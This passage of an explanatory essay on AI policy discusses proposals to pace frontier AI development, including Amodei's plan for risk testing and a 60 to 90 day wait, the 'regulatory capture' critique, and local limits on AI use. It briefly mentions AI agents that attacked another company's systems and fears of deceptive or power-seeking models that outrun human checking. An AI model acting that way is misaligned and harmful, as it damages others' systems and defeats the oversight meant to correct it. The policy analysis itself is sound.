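If research, law and regulation all move more slowly than AI, governments could slow AI down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and in November he set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

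Amodei's plan would require the companies that build the most advanced models to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block training it judged too risky. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

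The 90-day wait is meant to address the process Horvitz and West fear, in which AI designs AI faster than people can follow. Whether that is long enough depends on who does the research. A human team might complete one or two substantial studies in that time. Automated researchers working in 48-hour runs, like those of Chen and colleagues, could complete 45 runs one after another, and many more in parallel. But people would have to check the results, and Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think checking is the hardest part. A fixed wait could also end before anyone understood the new model. A stricter rule would end the wait only when the model had passed specified tests, such as blind audits, although nobody yet knows what score would be good enough.

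According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic could afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor could, and a slowdown might help today's leaders keep their position. But a slowdown would also delay Anthropic's own models, and the plan is aimed at frontier developers, not at small firms that use their products.

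A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to look closely at the details, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of capture by setting the threshold high enough to exclude small developers, having someone other than the companies choose the evaluators, and publishing the reasons for each decision to block or allow training. Even without capture, a 90-day delay in a model that could find new drugs might delay treatments, and foreign developers might not wait.

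Slowing the construction of new models also doesn't limit what existing ones may do in a particular field. Amodei's plan wouldn't affect a chatbot that a hospital already uses, or stop an insurer from treating a program's estimate as a limit on care. A hospital or court can deal with those problems without a halt to model training. Judge Neals, for example, banned his staff from drafting opinions with AI, a rule he could introduce at once and relax if better evidence appeared. London's approach, which permits only tested uses, requires limits like this.

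Local limits on AI use also have weaknesses. A doctor can consult a general chatbot on a personal phone despite the hospital's rules, and those rules would not have stopped the AI agents that attacked another company's systems in July 2026. People who accept Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast have less reason to slow the building of models, since they expect regulation and liability to delay the most serious uses anyway. Those who share Amodei's fear of deceptive or power-seeking models have more reason to slow it, because such a model could do harm before any hospital, court or school adopted it.
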